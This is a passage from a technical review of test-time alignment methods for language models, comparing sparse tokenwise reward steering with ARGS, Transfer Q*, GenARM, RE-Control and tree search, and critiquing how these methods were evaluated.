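| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

The scorers in the last two columns differ only in the loss, so their results are good evidence for the new loss. The lead over ARGS and Transfer Q\* is less reliable. The scorers learned from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, while ARGS and Transfer Q\* used smaller Skywork models that matched the size of the base model. The judge also belongs to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the 8-billion-parameter model, so the two are likely to share some preferences and mistakes, although the paper calls the judge independent. A check with GPT-4o on some of the later experiments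 found the same general trends.

The paper then compared tokenwise steering with best-of-8 and a block search with a budget of eight under matched conditions, using the same scorer for all three. Steering only 20% to 40% of the tokens matched the block search with a quarter to half of its computation. This conflicts with the results of Mudgal and colleagues on dialogue and of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who found that explicit values did little on single tokens. The new loss may explain the difference, since both earlier scorers gave or approximated one value for a whole response in a different way, but the paper's older-style scorer also improved on the unguided models. Another possible reason is that the base models were mostly pretrained models without instruction tuning, which left more for any guide to correct.

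Qwen3 base models steered at 20% to 40% of their tokens matched or exceeded Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions on most tests. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but remained behind on helpfulness and honesty, which the paper attributes to the base models' poor fluency. A guide can choose only among continuations the base model rates as likely, so it cannot supply an ability the base model lacks.

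When the method steered every token, raising the steering strength $\beta$ above 1 sometimes made the responses much worse, as with Qwen3-1.7B and 4B on instructions. Sparse steering still worked at higher values of $\beta$ and reached better scores with them. The paper describes this as a better balance between the reward and the base model's distribution, but it plots the share of steered tokens instead of KL divergence. That share can't stand in for KL divergence, because a few strongly steered tokens can cause as much drift as many weakly steered ones.

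### Autoregressive reward models and tree search

The sparse-steering baselines do not include GenARM. Xu and colleagues argue that GenARM is simpler than Controlled Decoding because it needs no separate value function. This is an advantage in training, but it does not show which method gains more reward for the same drift from the base model.

In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss GenARM together with RE-Control, which learns a value function. RE-Control uses gradients to change the base model's hidden states, as PPLM does, whereas GenARM reweights tokens. Because of this second difference, a win for GenARM over RE-Control would not establish that autoregressive rewards are better than learned values.

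Wang and colleagues doubt that any token-level guide works well on long responses, because it is hard to tell which of many tokens contributed to the final reward. Their method generates several complete responses, keeps the parts that score well, such as a good sentence in a translation, and has the model write new responses around them. It needs no trained guide but has to generate many responses before it returns one.

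Ding and colleagues also choose among longer passages, but their tree search uses implicit values. Because the aim is one good response, the search passes the highest value on a branch back up the tree, rather than the average that most tree searches use. The search raised the reward of Llama 3 8B on summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found explicit values better for choosing among blocks, so it would be useful to test a prefix scorer in place of the log-ratio in the same tree.
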